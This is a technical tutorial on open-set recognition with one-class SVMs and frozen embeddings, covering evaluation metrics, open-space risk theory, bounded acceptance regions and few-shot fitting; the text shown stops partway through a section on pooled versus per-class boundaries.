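# Open-set recognition with one-class SVMs on frozen embeddings

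## Closed-set and open-set recognition on frozen embeddings

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. Closed-set classification, by contrast, assumes that every test input belongs to a class seen in training. For example, if a closed-set classifier for a wildlife camera is trained only on elephants, buffalo, rhinoceroses, lions and hippopotamuses, it must assign a picture of a zebra to one of those five species, perhaps buffalo, whereas an open-set recogniser can reject the picture as belonging to none of them.

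A longer list of species does not remove the problem. SpeciesNet, an animal classifier built from more than 60 million images, covers about 2,000 species but cannot identify an animal outside that list, as noted in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi et al., 2025). *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia et al., 2026) gives a medical example, a diagnostic tool for five skin conditions that assigns a sixth condition to one of those five. Text systems have the same problem. The examples in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) include a conversational agent that receives a request outside its range and an authorship test given text by an unfamiliar writer.

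### Why a closed-set classifier always names a class

A neural classifier usually ends in a layer that computes one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Softmax probabilities sum to one for any input, because the numerators add up to the denominator. Suppose the wildlife classifier has only three species, and a picture of a buffalo produces logits of 5 for buffalo, 2 for rhinoceros and 1 for lion. The probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Now suppose the zebra produces logits of 1, −2 and −3. Every logit is four lower, so the evidence for every species is weaker. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities are the same, and the classifier labels the zebra a buffalo with 94% confidence.

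Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, note that softmax "by construction cannot return none of the known classes". They trained a small network on handwritten digits and then fed it characters from the Devanagari script. The network assigned most of the characters a high softmax probability for some digit. Many developers reject any input whose largest probability falls below a cut-off, but this method still accepts unknown inputs to which the network wrongly assigns a high probability.

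### Embeddings, prototypes and few-shot tasks

An alternative is to examine the input one step earlier, as an embedding, which is the vector an encoder network maps it to. A good encoder places inputs with similar content close together. A frozen encoder is a pre-trained one whose weights are not changed for the task at hand. Huo and colleagues froze BioCLIP-2, an encoder for images of living things, and trained only a small two-layer classifier on its output. Such additions are small. A linear layer from embeddings of 2,048 numbers to 100 bird species has 204,900 parameters, which Bahavan and colleagues put at 0.8% of the size of their encoder.

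The closeness of two embeddings u and v is often measured by cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The simplest model of a class is its prototype, the mean of the embeddings of its labelled examples. Suppose, in two dimensions, that class A has examples at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and class B has examples at (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The prototypes are then (0.9, 0.3) for A and (−0.3, 0.9) for B. An input at (2, 1) has similarity 0.99 to A and 0.14 to B, so it is assigned to A. An input at (0, −1) has similarity −0.32 to A and −0.95 to B, so it is also assigned to A, even though it resembles neither class. A cut-off on the similarity makes the classifier open-set by letting it reject such inputs.

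The example above is a 2-way 2-shot task, which is a type of few-shot task. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples (shots) of each. These N × K examples are the support set, so a 5-way 5-shot task has 25 support examples. The inputs to be classified are the queries. In the closed-set version, every query comes from one of the N classes. The open-set version adds queries from other classes. The benchmark in *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) uses equal numbers of queries from known and unknown classes.

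People reject unknown inputs in embedding space mainly to avoid retraining. Many open-set methods change how the classifier is trained, whereas a rule on frozen embeddings uses the encoder as it is. New classes are also easy to add. In *Class Geometry as Supervision for Sample-Efficient Open-World Detection* (2026), a new class is added as one more prototype, computed from a few examples, while the existing prototypes stay fixed. If the camera's owners later want to recognize zebras, five pictures may be enough to start.

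Another reason to prefer the embedding to the logits comes from *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a classifier's last layer gives near-zero weight to features that a class does not need, and so discards information that could reveal an unknown. For example, stripes may not help much to tell a buffalo from a lion, so they can vanish from the logits while remaining in the embedding.

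This approach depends on the encoder. If BioCLIP-2 mapped zebras and buffaloes to the same embeddings, no rule applied afterwards could separate them. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared three frozen encoders on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that CLIP, an encoder trained on images with their captions, best separated known from unknown classes. Huo and colleagues observe that prototypes draw poorer boundaries between the known classes than a trained classifier does, so their method combines the two.

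### Four neighbouring tasks

Classification with a reject option is much older than open-set recognition and easy to confuse with it. The system declines to answer when two known classes are both plausible. Suppose a picture of a dark shape at dusk gets logits of 3 for buffalo, 3 for rhinoceros and −1 for lion. Softmax gives 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. A cut-off at 0.9 rejects this picture, which is ambiguous but shows a known species, and accepts the unknown zebra at 0.936. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, states that "uncertain is not unknown", and an unknown input need not look uncertain to the system. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, accordingly class the reject option as a closed-set method.

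Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, illustrate the harm of the confusion with a support vector machine that separates bicycles from airplanes by a hyperplane in feature space. The classifier's confidence grows with distance from the hyperplane, so if an object is neither a bicycle nor an airplane but lies far out on the airplane side, the classifier labels it an airplane with high confidence.

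Anomaly detection looks for departures from a body of normal data. On the wildlife camera, an anomaly detector might flag the zebra, but it would not tell an elephant from a lion. Anomaly detectors are often trained by one-class classification, in which a method learns from examples of a single class, with few or no counter-examples, and rejects whatever falls outside it. The one-class support vector machine is a standard method of this kind. To use it with five species, one can pool them into a single "known" class, which discards the differences between them, or fit one model per species. Geng and colleagues report poor results for both. Mahdavi and Carvalho say that one-class models with a suitable threshold limit the risk of labelling inputs far from all training data, but find them less stable than dedicated open-set methods. The experiments in both surveys mostly predate today's large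 pre-trained encoders, so they do not show how well one-class models work on frozen embeddings.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection determines whether an input comes from the same distribution as the training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates two ways that distribution can change, using a classifier for dogs and cats. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a covariate shift, because the picture looks different but the label is the same. A fox is a semantic shift, because neither label is correct. An OOD detector may flag both, but an open-set recogniser should reject the fox and still classify the dog as a dog. Huo and colleagues make the same point with night-time infrared pictures, which look nothing like the daylight training photographs but show known species. Running an OOD detector before the classifier would reject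 those pictures.

### The decision and its outcomes

An open-set recogniser makes a decision in two parts. It computes a rejection score r(x), which says how foreign the query x looks, and compares it with a threshold τ:

- if r(x) > τ, answer "unknown";
- if r(x) ≤ τ, answer with the best-matching known class.

With prototypes, r(x) can be one minus the highest cosine similarity. Many papers, including that of Bahavan and colleagues, use a score that is high for familiar inputs, so their inequalities are reversed. The system may correctly accept or wrongly reject a known query, and may correctly reject or wrongly accept an unknown one. Even when it accepts a known query, it can still assign the wrong label. Raising τ makes the system accept more known queries, but also more unknown ones. The choice of τ therefore depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A wildlife survey may tolerate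 a few zebras labeled as another species, while a clinic may not want an unknown skin disease labeled as a known one.

The following invented results for ten queries, six known and four unknown, are enough to show how the usual measures work.

| Animal in the picture | Status | Best-matching class | Rejection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | known | elephant | 0.10 |
| Lion | known | lion | 0.15 |
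| Buffalo | known | buffalo | 0.20 |
| Hippopotamus | known | rhinoceros (wrong) | 0.25 |
| Rhinoceros | known | rhinoceros | 0.30 |
| Zebra | unknown | buffalo | 0.50 |
| Giraffe | unknown | lion | 0.55 |
| Impala | unknown | buffalo | 0.60 |
| Elephant, infrared | known | elephant | 0.65 |
| Baboon | unknown | lion | 0.80 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unknown has a higher rejection score than a random known. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes how to compute it by counting correctly ordered pairs, with a tie worth one half. Six knowns and four unknowns make 24 pairs. The five knowns at the top of the table score below every unknown, which gives 20 correct pairs, and the infrared elephant scores below only the baboon, which gives one more. The AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.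 Even plain softmax confidence reached 0.931 on the African animals of Huo and colleagues, with ten known classes and unknowns chosen to resemble them.

FPR@95 is the share of unknowns that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of knowns. With six knowns, 95% means all six, so τ must rise to 0.65 to admit the infrared elephant. That threshold also admits the zebra, the giraffe and the impala, which are three of the four unknowns, so FPR@95 is 75% even though the AUROC is a respectable 0.875. A threshold of 0.40 is better, since it accepts five of the six knowns and no unknowns, but the AUROC can't be used to find it. If the scores in the field were half their values in the table, the ranking and the AUROC would be unchanged, but a threshold of 0.40 would accept all ten queries.

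In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, a softmax-based OOD detector, with CIFAR-10 photographs as knowns and pictures of house numbers as unknowns. Although its AUROC was 0.899, the threshold that accepted 95% of the photographs also accepted 50.9% of the house numbers. They also found that papers disagree about which side counts as "positive", so two figures called FPR@95 may measure opposite errors.

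The hippopotamus's wrong label doesn't affect AUROC or FPR@95, but it does lower the open-set classification rate (OSCR), which Dhamija and colleagues introduced. OSCR plots the correct classification rate (CCR), the share of all knowns that the system both accepts and labels correctly, against the false positive rate (FPR), here the share of unknowns accepted, at each threshold. In the table, CCR climbs to 4/6 before the system accepts any unknowns, stays there until it has accepted three of the four, and reaches 5/6 when it accepts the infrared elephant. The area under the curve is 0.75 × 4/6 + 0.25 × 5/6, about 0.708. If the hippopotamus had been labeled correctly, the area would be 0.875, the same as the AUROC. At the far right of the curve, where the system accepts everything, CCR equals closed-set accuracy.

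OSCR can therefore never exceed closed-set accuracy, and the gap between them reflects how difficult the unknowns are. In one configuration on a bird benchmark, with 100 known species, Bahavan and colleagues obtained a closed-set accuracy of 77.3%. OSCR was 68.3% when the unknown birds were fairly distinct from the known ones and 62.2% when they were close relatives. Single points on the curve can be more informative than the area under it. In the digit experiment of Dhamija and colleagues, softmax confidence labelled 90% of the digits correctly while accepting 10% of the Devanagari characters. When they tightened the threshold to accept only 1% of those characters, it labelled 8% of the digits correctly.

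*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) "vigorously" discourages the use of AUROC for open-set systems, on the grounds that it measures only OOD detection. That seems too strict for anyone who wants to study the rejection score separately from the classifier, but it is a sound objection to reporting AUROC alone. The area under the OSCR curve is also limited because, like AUROC, it averages over thresholds, while a deployed system uses a single threshold.

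Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore prefer operational open-set accuracy. They set the threshold on validation data that includes stand-in unknowns, then test on other unknowns without changing it. This is closer to practice, but the threshold may not transfer well to new data. *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) found that thresholds that gave the desired performance in validation did not necessarily do so for new people. Its test with masked faces had only 47 genuine pairs, from nine people, so changing one decision moved the acceptance rate by about two percentage points. A 5-way 5-shot task has even less data for setting a threshold, with 25 support examples in all.

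## The theory of open space and bounded acceptance regions

The theory of open-set recognition is mostly about the size of the region in which a recogniser accepts queries as known. It began in 2013, when Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the first formal definition of the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition*.

### Openness

They began with a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

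The target classes are the classes the system has to identify. With five known and five unknown species, there are five training classes, five target classes and ten testing classes, so openness is 1 − √(10/15), about 18%. With 45 unknown species, it is 1 − √(10/55), about 57%. With no unknown species, openness is zero.

Geng and colleagues noticed that the formula can give a negative value when a system trains on more classes than it has to identify. With 10 training classes, 3 target classes and 15 testing classes, it gives 1 − √(20/18), about −5%. Their version replaces the target classes with the training classes, which gives 1 − √(20/25), about 11%. The two versions agree for the five species because the system has to identify every class it trained on.

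Both versions depend only on the number of classes. Five unknown kinds of antelope and five unknown kinds of furniture both give 18%, although a wildlife classifier would surely reject the furniture more easily. The count is also hard to obtain outside a benchmark, since nobody knows in advance how many unknown classes will appear.

### Open-space risk

Open space is the part of the embedding space far from any training example. A recogniser has no good basis for labelling a query there. Scheirer and colleagues appeal to the principle of indifference, which gives all alternatives equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. A uniform probability can't extend over an infinite space, so they confine the problem to a very large ball S, which contains the training data and the open space O, and compare volumes inside it. Let f(x) be 1 where the recogniser accepts x as the class of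 interest and 0 elsewhere. The open-space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The open-space risk is the fraction of the recogniser's accepted volume that lies in open space. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the buffalo examples fill a disc of radius 1 and the recogniser accepts a disc of radius 2 with the same centre. It accepts an area of 4π, of which 3π is open space, so the risk is 0.75.

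The open-set objective is to find the f that minimises R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets its weight. If f could be any function, a recogniser that accepts only a tiny ball around each training picture would minimise this sum, because it makes no training errors and accepts no open space, but it would reject nearly every new buffalo. The definition therefore relies on restricting f to a family of reasonably smooth functions.

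It also leaves "far" unspecified. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, attributes the difficulty of using the theory to defining O and finding a computable risk term. One later definition defines open space as all points in S that are more than a distance r from every training example. The choice of r matters a great deal because a larger r makes the same recogniser look safer.

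### Half-spaces and slabs

An ordinary linear support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes by the hyperplane with the widest margin between them. It accepts x as the positive class when the score w·x + b is greater than 0, where w is a vector perpendicular to the hyperplane and b is the bias. On the positive side, the score rises with distance from the hyperplane. With w = (1, 0) and b = −2, the point (3, 0) scores 1 and the point (1000, 0) scores 998. The SVM therefore accepts everything on that side, which is half of the space. The wide margin helps separate the two classes, but it doesn't limit how far the accepted region extends away from the negative class.

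To estimate the risk, Scheirer and colleagues draw a ball of radius r around the training data and a much larger one of radius R, and count the shell between them as open space. In d dimensions, the risk of the half-space is about 1 − (r/R)^d. This risk is 0.99 even in two dimensions when R is ten times r.

A linear one-class SVM has the same defect because its acceptance region is also a half-space. It has no second class, so it separates the training data from the origin and accepts x when w·x ≥ ρ for some offset ρ.

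Scheirer and colleagues proposed the 1-vs-set machine as a first remedy. It trains a linear SVM, binary or one-class, then adds a second hyperplane parallel to the SVM's own, on the far side of the class, and accepts only points in the slab between the two. The planes are first placed so that they just contain the positive training examples. Each plane is then shifted from one training score to the next to lower the combined risk. If q is the width of the slab divided by the width of the positive data, the main part of the open-space term is q + 1/q. This is lowest, at 2, when the slab fits the data, and rises to 2.5 when the slab is twice or half as wide. Further terms let the user tighten or loosen each plane separately.

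They tested the 1-vs-set machine on 88 classes of photographs, training each recogniser on one class of interest and a few examples from five others. The unknown classes came from a different image collection. They compared F-measures rather than accuracy, because a recogniser that accepts one of 100 positives and none of 100,000 negatives is 99.9% accurate but almost useless. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted inputs that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class's inputs accepted). The 1-vs-set machines beat ordinary linear SVMs by a statistically significant margin in all but one comparison across this test and a harder one with 212 classes. In a further test, they cut the number of negative classes seen in training from 30 to three, which raised openness from 42% to 82%. Every binary classifier got worse, but the 1-vs-set machine wrongly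 accepted far fewer inputs than the others.

The slab is still infinite in every direction parallel to its planes, so nearly all of it lies far from the data. Scheirer and colleagues define open-space risk by dividing by the accepted volume. They argue that the slab's risk is close to zero because a slab of fixed width takes up a vanishing share of a ball as the ball grows, but that argument divides by the volume of the ball instead. Geng and colleagues also conclude that the open-space risk remains.

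### When a radial basis function kernel closes the region

A curved boundary can do what two flat ones cannot. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel measures the similarity of two points as K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 when they coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. A larger γ makes it fall faster. A binary SVM with this kernel gives x the score

f(x) = Σ yᵢαᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b

and accepts x if the score is positive. The xᵢ are the support vectors, which are the training examples that determine the boundary. Each has a positive weight αᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is +1 for the class of interest and −1 for the others.

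Since similarity fades with distance, one might expect the accepted region to be bounded automatically. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, showed that this is wrong. Their theorem states that the region is bounded if and only if the bias b is negative. The proof is short:

1. Move x away from every support vector. Each K(xᵢ, x) approaches 0. There are finitely many support vectors with fixed weights, so the whole sum approaches 0 and f(x) approaches b.
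2. Suppose b is negative. Beyond some distance D from all the support vectors, the sum is too small to outweigh b, so f(x) is negative. Every accepted point therefore lies within D of a support vector, and a finite number of balls of radius D is a bounded region.
3. Suppose b is positive. Beyond some distance D, the sum is too small to cancel b, so f(x) is positive. The SVM accepts everything out there, and the region is unbounded.

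If the bias is exactly zero, the acceptance region may or may not be bounded, because the sum can approach zero from above or below depending on the training data. A negative bias is therefore necessary to guarantee a bounded region, although a particular region can be bounded without one.

In practice, the bias is often negative even when training doesn't enforce it. When Mendes Júnior and colleagues trained one class against all the others, most of the SVMs had a negative bias, but when they trained one class against one other, only about half did. They suggest informally that many negative examples tend to surround the positive ones. They illustrate this with an artificial dataset in which one class forms a ring around two others. Each inner class gets a bounded region, but the ring's region extends to infinity because no other class lies outside it. Their method adds a term λb to the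 quantity that the SVM minimises, which pushes the bias down, and discards any setting that leaves the bias at zero or above.

A one-class SVM with an RBF kernel needs no such correction. Its score is

f(x) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) − ρ

where the weights are positive and can be scaled to sum to 1, and ρ is the value that the sum takes on the boundary of the region. The kernel is positive everywhere, so ρ is positive too. Far from the data the score approaches −ρ, which is negative, so the region is bounded whatever the training examples look like. (LibSVM, a widely used SVM library, also writes binary SVMs with −ρ in place of b, so there the condition for a bounded region is a positive ρ.) Fitting one such model per class and rejecting a query that none of them accepts keeps the whole known region bounded.

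The same formula limits how far the region can reach. The weights sum to 1, so the weighted sum of similarities can't exceed the similarity to the nearest support vector. An accepted query must therefore lie within √(ln(1/ρ)/γ) of a training example. With ρ = 0.6, that distance is 1.01 for γ = 0.5 and 7.15 for γ = 0.01.

### Probabilities that fade with distance

Scheirer, Jain and Boult generalised the idea in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014). In a compact abating probability (CAP) model, the probability that a point belongs to a class decreases as the point moves from known data towards open space. Accepting only points whose probability is above a threshold gives a bounded region.

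The Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM), as Geng and colleagues describe it, combines two SVMs. A one-class SVM first rejects any query whose estimated probability of belonging to the class is 0.001 or less. A binary SVM then scores the remaining queries. The method uses Weibull distributions, which come from extreme value theory (the statistics of unusually large or small values), to convert these scores into two probabilities, that the query belongs to the class and that it does not come from the competing classes. The W-SVM multiplies the two and accepts the class with the highest product if that product reaches a second threshold.

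The recommended second threshold is half the openness. Suppose a query gets probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, whose product is 0.20. With five known and five unknown species, the threshold is about 0.09, and the system accepts the query. With 45 unknown species, the threshold rises to about 0.29, and the system rejects the same query. Setting the threshold therefore requires the number of unknown classes, which Geng and colleagues point out is usually unavailable. They also question using one threshold for all classes, since classes may be spread very differently in the feature space.

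According to Mendes Júnior and colleagues, the one-class gate makes the W-SVM's acceptance region bounded, and the extreme value theory contributes nothing to this guarantee. The W-SVM's successor, the PI-SVM, supports this. *Multi-Class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* (Jain, Scheirer and Boult, 2014) dropped the gate and modelled the positive training examples near the decision boundary. The PI-SVM can accept an unbounded region if the bias falls within the range of scores used for the Weibull fit.

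CAP models need not involve an SVM. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) proves that a threshold can reduce the open-space risk of any non-negative weighted sum of CAP models to zero. Its own classifier is close to the prototype rule and accepts a query only within a fixed distance of a class mean, so each class gets a ball. A cut-off on cosine similarity accepts an infinite cone if the embeddings keep their original lengths, because points such as (2, 1) and (2000, 1000) have the same cosine similarity to any prototype. The paper also notes that many rejection rules do not limit open-space risk, including softmax over distances to class means, which can still give the nearest class a probability close to 1 when a query is far from all the means.

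*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) brought these ideas to deep networks with OpenMax, which replaces only the softmax of a trained network. For each class, OpenMax averages the logit vectors of the correctly classified training examples and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances between those vectors and their average. For a new input, the fitted distributions estimate the probability that the input is an outlier for each of the top few classes. OpenMax shrinks the logits of those classes accordingly, uses the total amount removed as the logit for a new "unknown" class, and applies softmax to all the logits. It rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

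Suppose a picture of a zebra gets logits of 5 for buffalo, 2 for rhinoceros and 1 for lion. If these logits are so far from the average buffalo's that OpenMax keeps only a fifth of the buffalo logit and moves the rest to "unknown", the new logits are 1 for buffalo, 2 for rhinoceros, 1 for lion and 4 for "unknown". The probability of "unknown" is then 81%, so the system rejects the picture.

OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 test images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. The test set had 50,000 known images, 15,000 unknown images and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are patterns meaningless to people but generated to get a confident label. OpenMax's F-measure was 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine on the same logits. However, its Weibull fit used the 20 largest distances in each class, more than a 5-shot task provides.

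Bendale and Boult also offer a proof that OpenMax bounds open-space risk in the space of logits. It treats OpenMax as a weighted combination of functions that fade with distance, and relies on their earlier theorems, which require non-negative weights, but logits can be negative. Subtracting 10 from each of the zebra's logits gives −5, −8 and −9. Again keeping a fifth of the first changes them to −1, −8 and −9, with −4 for "unknown". The probability of buffalo is then 95%, slightly higher than the 94% from plain softmax. So the proof does not cover the algorithm as they wrote it, although OpenMax may still work well on ordinary images.

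### What a bounded region is worth

A bounded region can still be almost entirely open space. Suppose a class fills a ball of radius 1 in an embedding space of 2,048 dimensions, and the recogniser accepts everything within 1.01 of the centre. Volume grows with the 2,048th power of the radius, so the original ball makes up only about one part in 700 million of the accepted volume. The open-space risk is practically 1, the same as for a half-space, so in high dimensions the measure hardly distinguishes a tight boundary from none. It also weights all volume equally, while real unknowns occupy particular places. Shrinking the region until the risk is zero does not solve the problem, since Bendale and Boult concede in their 2015 paper that such a threshold may leave "minimal or no generalization ability".

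Many systems scale every embedding to length 1, which puts them all on a sphere where no two points are more than 2 apart. The RBF kernel therefore never falls below exp(−4γ), and no query can be far enough away for the limit argument to apply. With γ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, for example, the theorem guarantees a bounded region, but opposite points still have a similarity of exp(−2), or about 0.135, so the one-class SVM would accept the entire sphere. Training would normally produce a larger ρ, but rejecting distant queries would then depend on the fit to the data, not on the sign of the offset. The linear one-class SVM accepts an infinite half-space when embeddings can have any length, but on the sphere it accepts only a cap if ρ is positive. This cap is the same region that a cut-off on cosine similarity to the direction w would accept.

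The more serious limitation concerns unknowns that resemble known classes. If open space begins at a distance r from the training data, a zebra whose embedding lies within r of a training buffalo's is not in open space. Accepting the zebra is a mistake, but it adds nothing to the open-space risk. Bendale and Boult acknowledge the same weakness in OpenMax. An unfamiliar kind of shark may produce logits too similar to those of a known shark for the distance test to reject it, so they also keep a threshold on the highest probability.

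The guarantee also does not extend to the input images. The 2015 theorems cover linear transformations of the feature space, but a deep encoder is nonlinear. Images that look nothing alike can have nearly the same embedding, so a small region of embedding space may correspond to a large and varied set of images.

The experiments don't show a clear advantage for bounded methods. Mendes Júnior and colleagues compared nine methods on a wide range of datasets, with three to twelve known classes. Their own bounded method ranked first on most measures, but the PI-SVM, which doesn't guarantee a bounded region, was close behind. In earlier experiments by Scheirer and colleagues, the binary 1-vs-set machine, whose acceptance region is an infinite slab, beat SVMs with RBF kernels in all but one comparison. However, that result is weakened by the use of LibSVM's default settings for the RBF models.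 For the one-class SVM, these settings allow up to half the training examples to fall outside the region.

The 2019 survey *Learning and the Unknown* acknowledges that many open-set algorithms provably bound the risk from unknown classes, but calls then-current techniques "genuinely insufficient", especially for deep networks. Boult and Scheirer, who developed the 1-vs-set machine and the W-SVM, co-wrote the survey. Like the earlier surveys, it predates most of today's large pre-trained encoders.

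## Fitting a one-class SVM to a few support embeddings

A one-class SVM with an RBF kernel accepts a bounded region because its score falls below zero far from the data. Fitting one means finding the weights and the offset in that score. The usual method comes from Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. They wanted a simple region that new points from the same source would fall outside with a probability chosen in advance. They had large unlabelled datasets in mind, and several of the method's settings behave oddly with a support set of only 5 or 25 embeddings.

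### The optimisation problem

The method maps each training example xᵢ to a vector Φ(xᵢ) in a feature space, where the inner product of two mapped points equals their kernel similarity K. It then looks for the hyperplane that separates the mapped examples from the origin with the widest margin. With ℓ training examples, the problem in its original, or primal, form is

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νℓ)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ

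subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The hyperplane lies at a distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin, so a small ‖w‖ and a large ρ both push it towards the data. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the hyperplane. The setting ν (nu), between 0 and 1, controls the penalty on slack, and a small ν means a large penalty for leaving an example outside.

The RBF kernel's feature space has infinitely many dimensions, so nobody can write w down. Lagrange multipliers get around this. Setting the derivatives to zero gives w = Σ αᵢΦ(xᵢ), with one weight αᵢ per training example, and leaves the dual problem:

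minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νℓ) and Σ αᵢ = 1.

The dual needs only the similarities between training examples. For 25 support examples that is a 25 × 25 table, however long the embeddings are. Minimising the sum moves weight towards examples that are unlike the others, which tend to lie at the edge of the data. Solving the dual gives the weights for the score introduced earlier,

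f(x) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) − ρ

and the model accepts x if f(x) ≥ 0. An example whose weight lies strictly between 0 and the cap 1/(νℓ) sits exactly on the boundary, so its own weighted sum of similarities gives ρ. To match the rejection score defined earlier, take r(x) = 1 − Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x). The default threshold τ is then 1 − ρ.

### The ν-property

Every training example outside the boundary has its weight at the cap, 1/(νℓ). The weights sum to 1, so at most νℓ examples can be at the cap, which makes ν an upper bound on the fraction of training examples outside the boundary. It is also a lower bound on the fraction of support vectors, because at least νℓ nonzero weights are needed to reach a sum of 1.

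The documentation for scikit-learn's *OneClassSVM*, a Python implementation built on LibSVM, includes an example with five training points, as in a 5-shot class. The points are the numbers 0, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 1, and the model uses γ = 1 and ν = 0.5. Since νℓ is 2.5, at most two points can fall outside the boundary and at least three must be support vectors. The printed scores match weights of 0.4 on 0, 0.4 on 1 and 0.2 on 0.44. These weights give weighted similarities of about 0.71 for 0, 0.82 for each of the middle three numbers and 0.69 for 1. Because ρ is 0.82, the model rejects 0 and 1, two of its five training points.

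The ν-property applies only to the training examples. For new points, Schölkopf and colleagues proved a separate bound on the probability of falling outside a slightly enlarged region. In the seminar talk *Support Vector Novelty Detection*, Weinstein (2009) calls this bound too loose to apply directly in practice. One of its terms is (2/ℓ) log₂(ℓ²/2δ), where ℓ is the number of training examples and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. In a 5-shot task with δ = 0.05, this term is about 3.2, so the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1.

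### The kernel on unit-length embeddings

If u and v have length 1, then ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), and the RBF kernel becomes

K(u, v) = exp(−2γ(1 − cos(u, v))).

The similarity now depends only on the cosine. With γ = 1, a cosine of 1 gives a similarity of 1, a cosine of 0.75 gives 0.607, and a cosine of 0 gives 0.135. A one-class SVM on normalised embeddings therefore uses the same cosines as the prototype rule, but transforms each one before averaging.

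Tax and Duin, in *Support Vector Data Description* (2004), approach the problem through a ball instead of a hyperplane. Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the smallest ball in feature space that holds most of the mapped examples. It minimises

R² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where a is the centre, R is the radius and C is the price of slack. Its dual is to maximise Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), with weights that sum to 1 and do not exceed C. With an RBF kernel, K(xᵢ, xᵢ) is always 1, so the first sum is 1 whatever the weights are. What remains is the one-class SVM's dual with C = 1/(νℓ).

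The two decision rules also agree. The squared distance of a query x from the centre is a constant minus 2 Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), so the query is inside the ball exactly when this weighted similarity is high enough. Geometrically, all the mapped points lie on a sphere around the origin, and a ball cuts out the same cap of that sphere as a hyperplane does. The linear kernel behaves the same way on unit-length embeddings, because u·u is 1 there too.

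Chang, Lee and Lin prove in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description* that, in the ball version, every C above 1 gives the same ball, the smallest one that holds all the examples. With ℓ examples, C = 1/(νℓ), so every ν below 1/ℓ gives the same boundary. They also prove that the best radius is not unique when every weight is either zero or at the cap. That can happen only if νℓ is a whole number, as with ten examples and ν = 0.5. Any radius within an interval is then equally good, and LibSVM sets the threshold by taking the midpoint as a convention.

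### From support set to decision

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Pass every support example through the frozen encoder.
2. Subtract a fixed mean vector from each embedding and scale the result to length 1.
3. Solve the dual, either for all the support examples together or for each class separately.
4. Set a threshold τ on the rejection score.
5. Process the query in the same way, with the same mean vector, and reject it if r(x) > τ.
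6. Give an accepted query the label of the prototype with the highest cosine similarity.

The second step matters because embeddings often share a large component, which makes them all look similar. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but once we subtract their mean, (3, 0), their cosine is −1.

The mean vector should come from a broad collection of other inputs, such as unlabelled pictures from the same cameras. With one example of one class, subtracting the class's own mean leaves a vector of zeros, which has no direction. The problem is harder to notice with five examples. If five unit-length buffalo embeddings all have the same cosine with one another, subtracting their mean gives every pair a cosine of −0.25, whether the original cosine was 0.9 or 0.1, so it removes the information about how tight the class was. Any query that was equally similar to all five is then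 at right angles to all of them. A buffalo with a cosine of 0.75 to each example and a zebra with a cosine of 0.2 to each would get the same rejection score.

### One pooled boundary or one per class

A one-class model can cover several known classes with one pooled boundary or with one boundary per class. Mendes Júnior and colleagues point out that once a pooled boundary has accepted a query, any multiclass classifier can assign it to a class.

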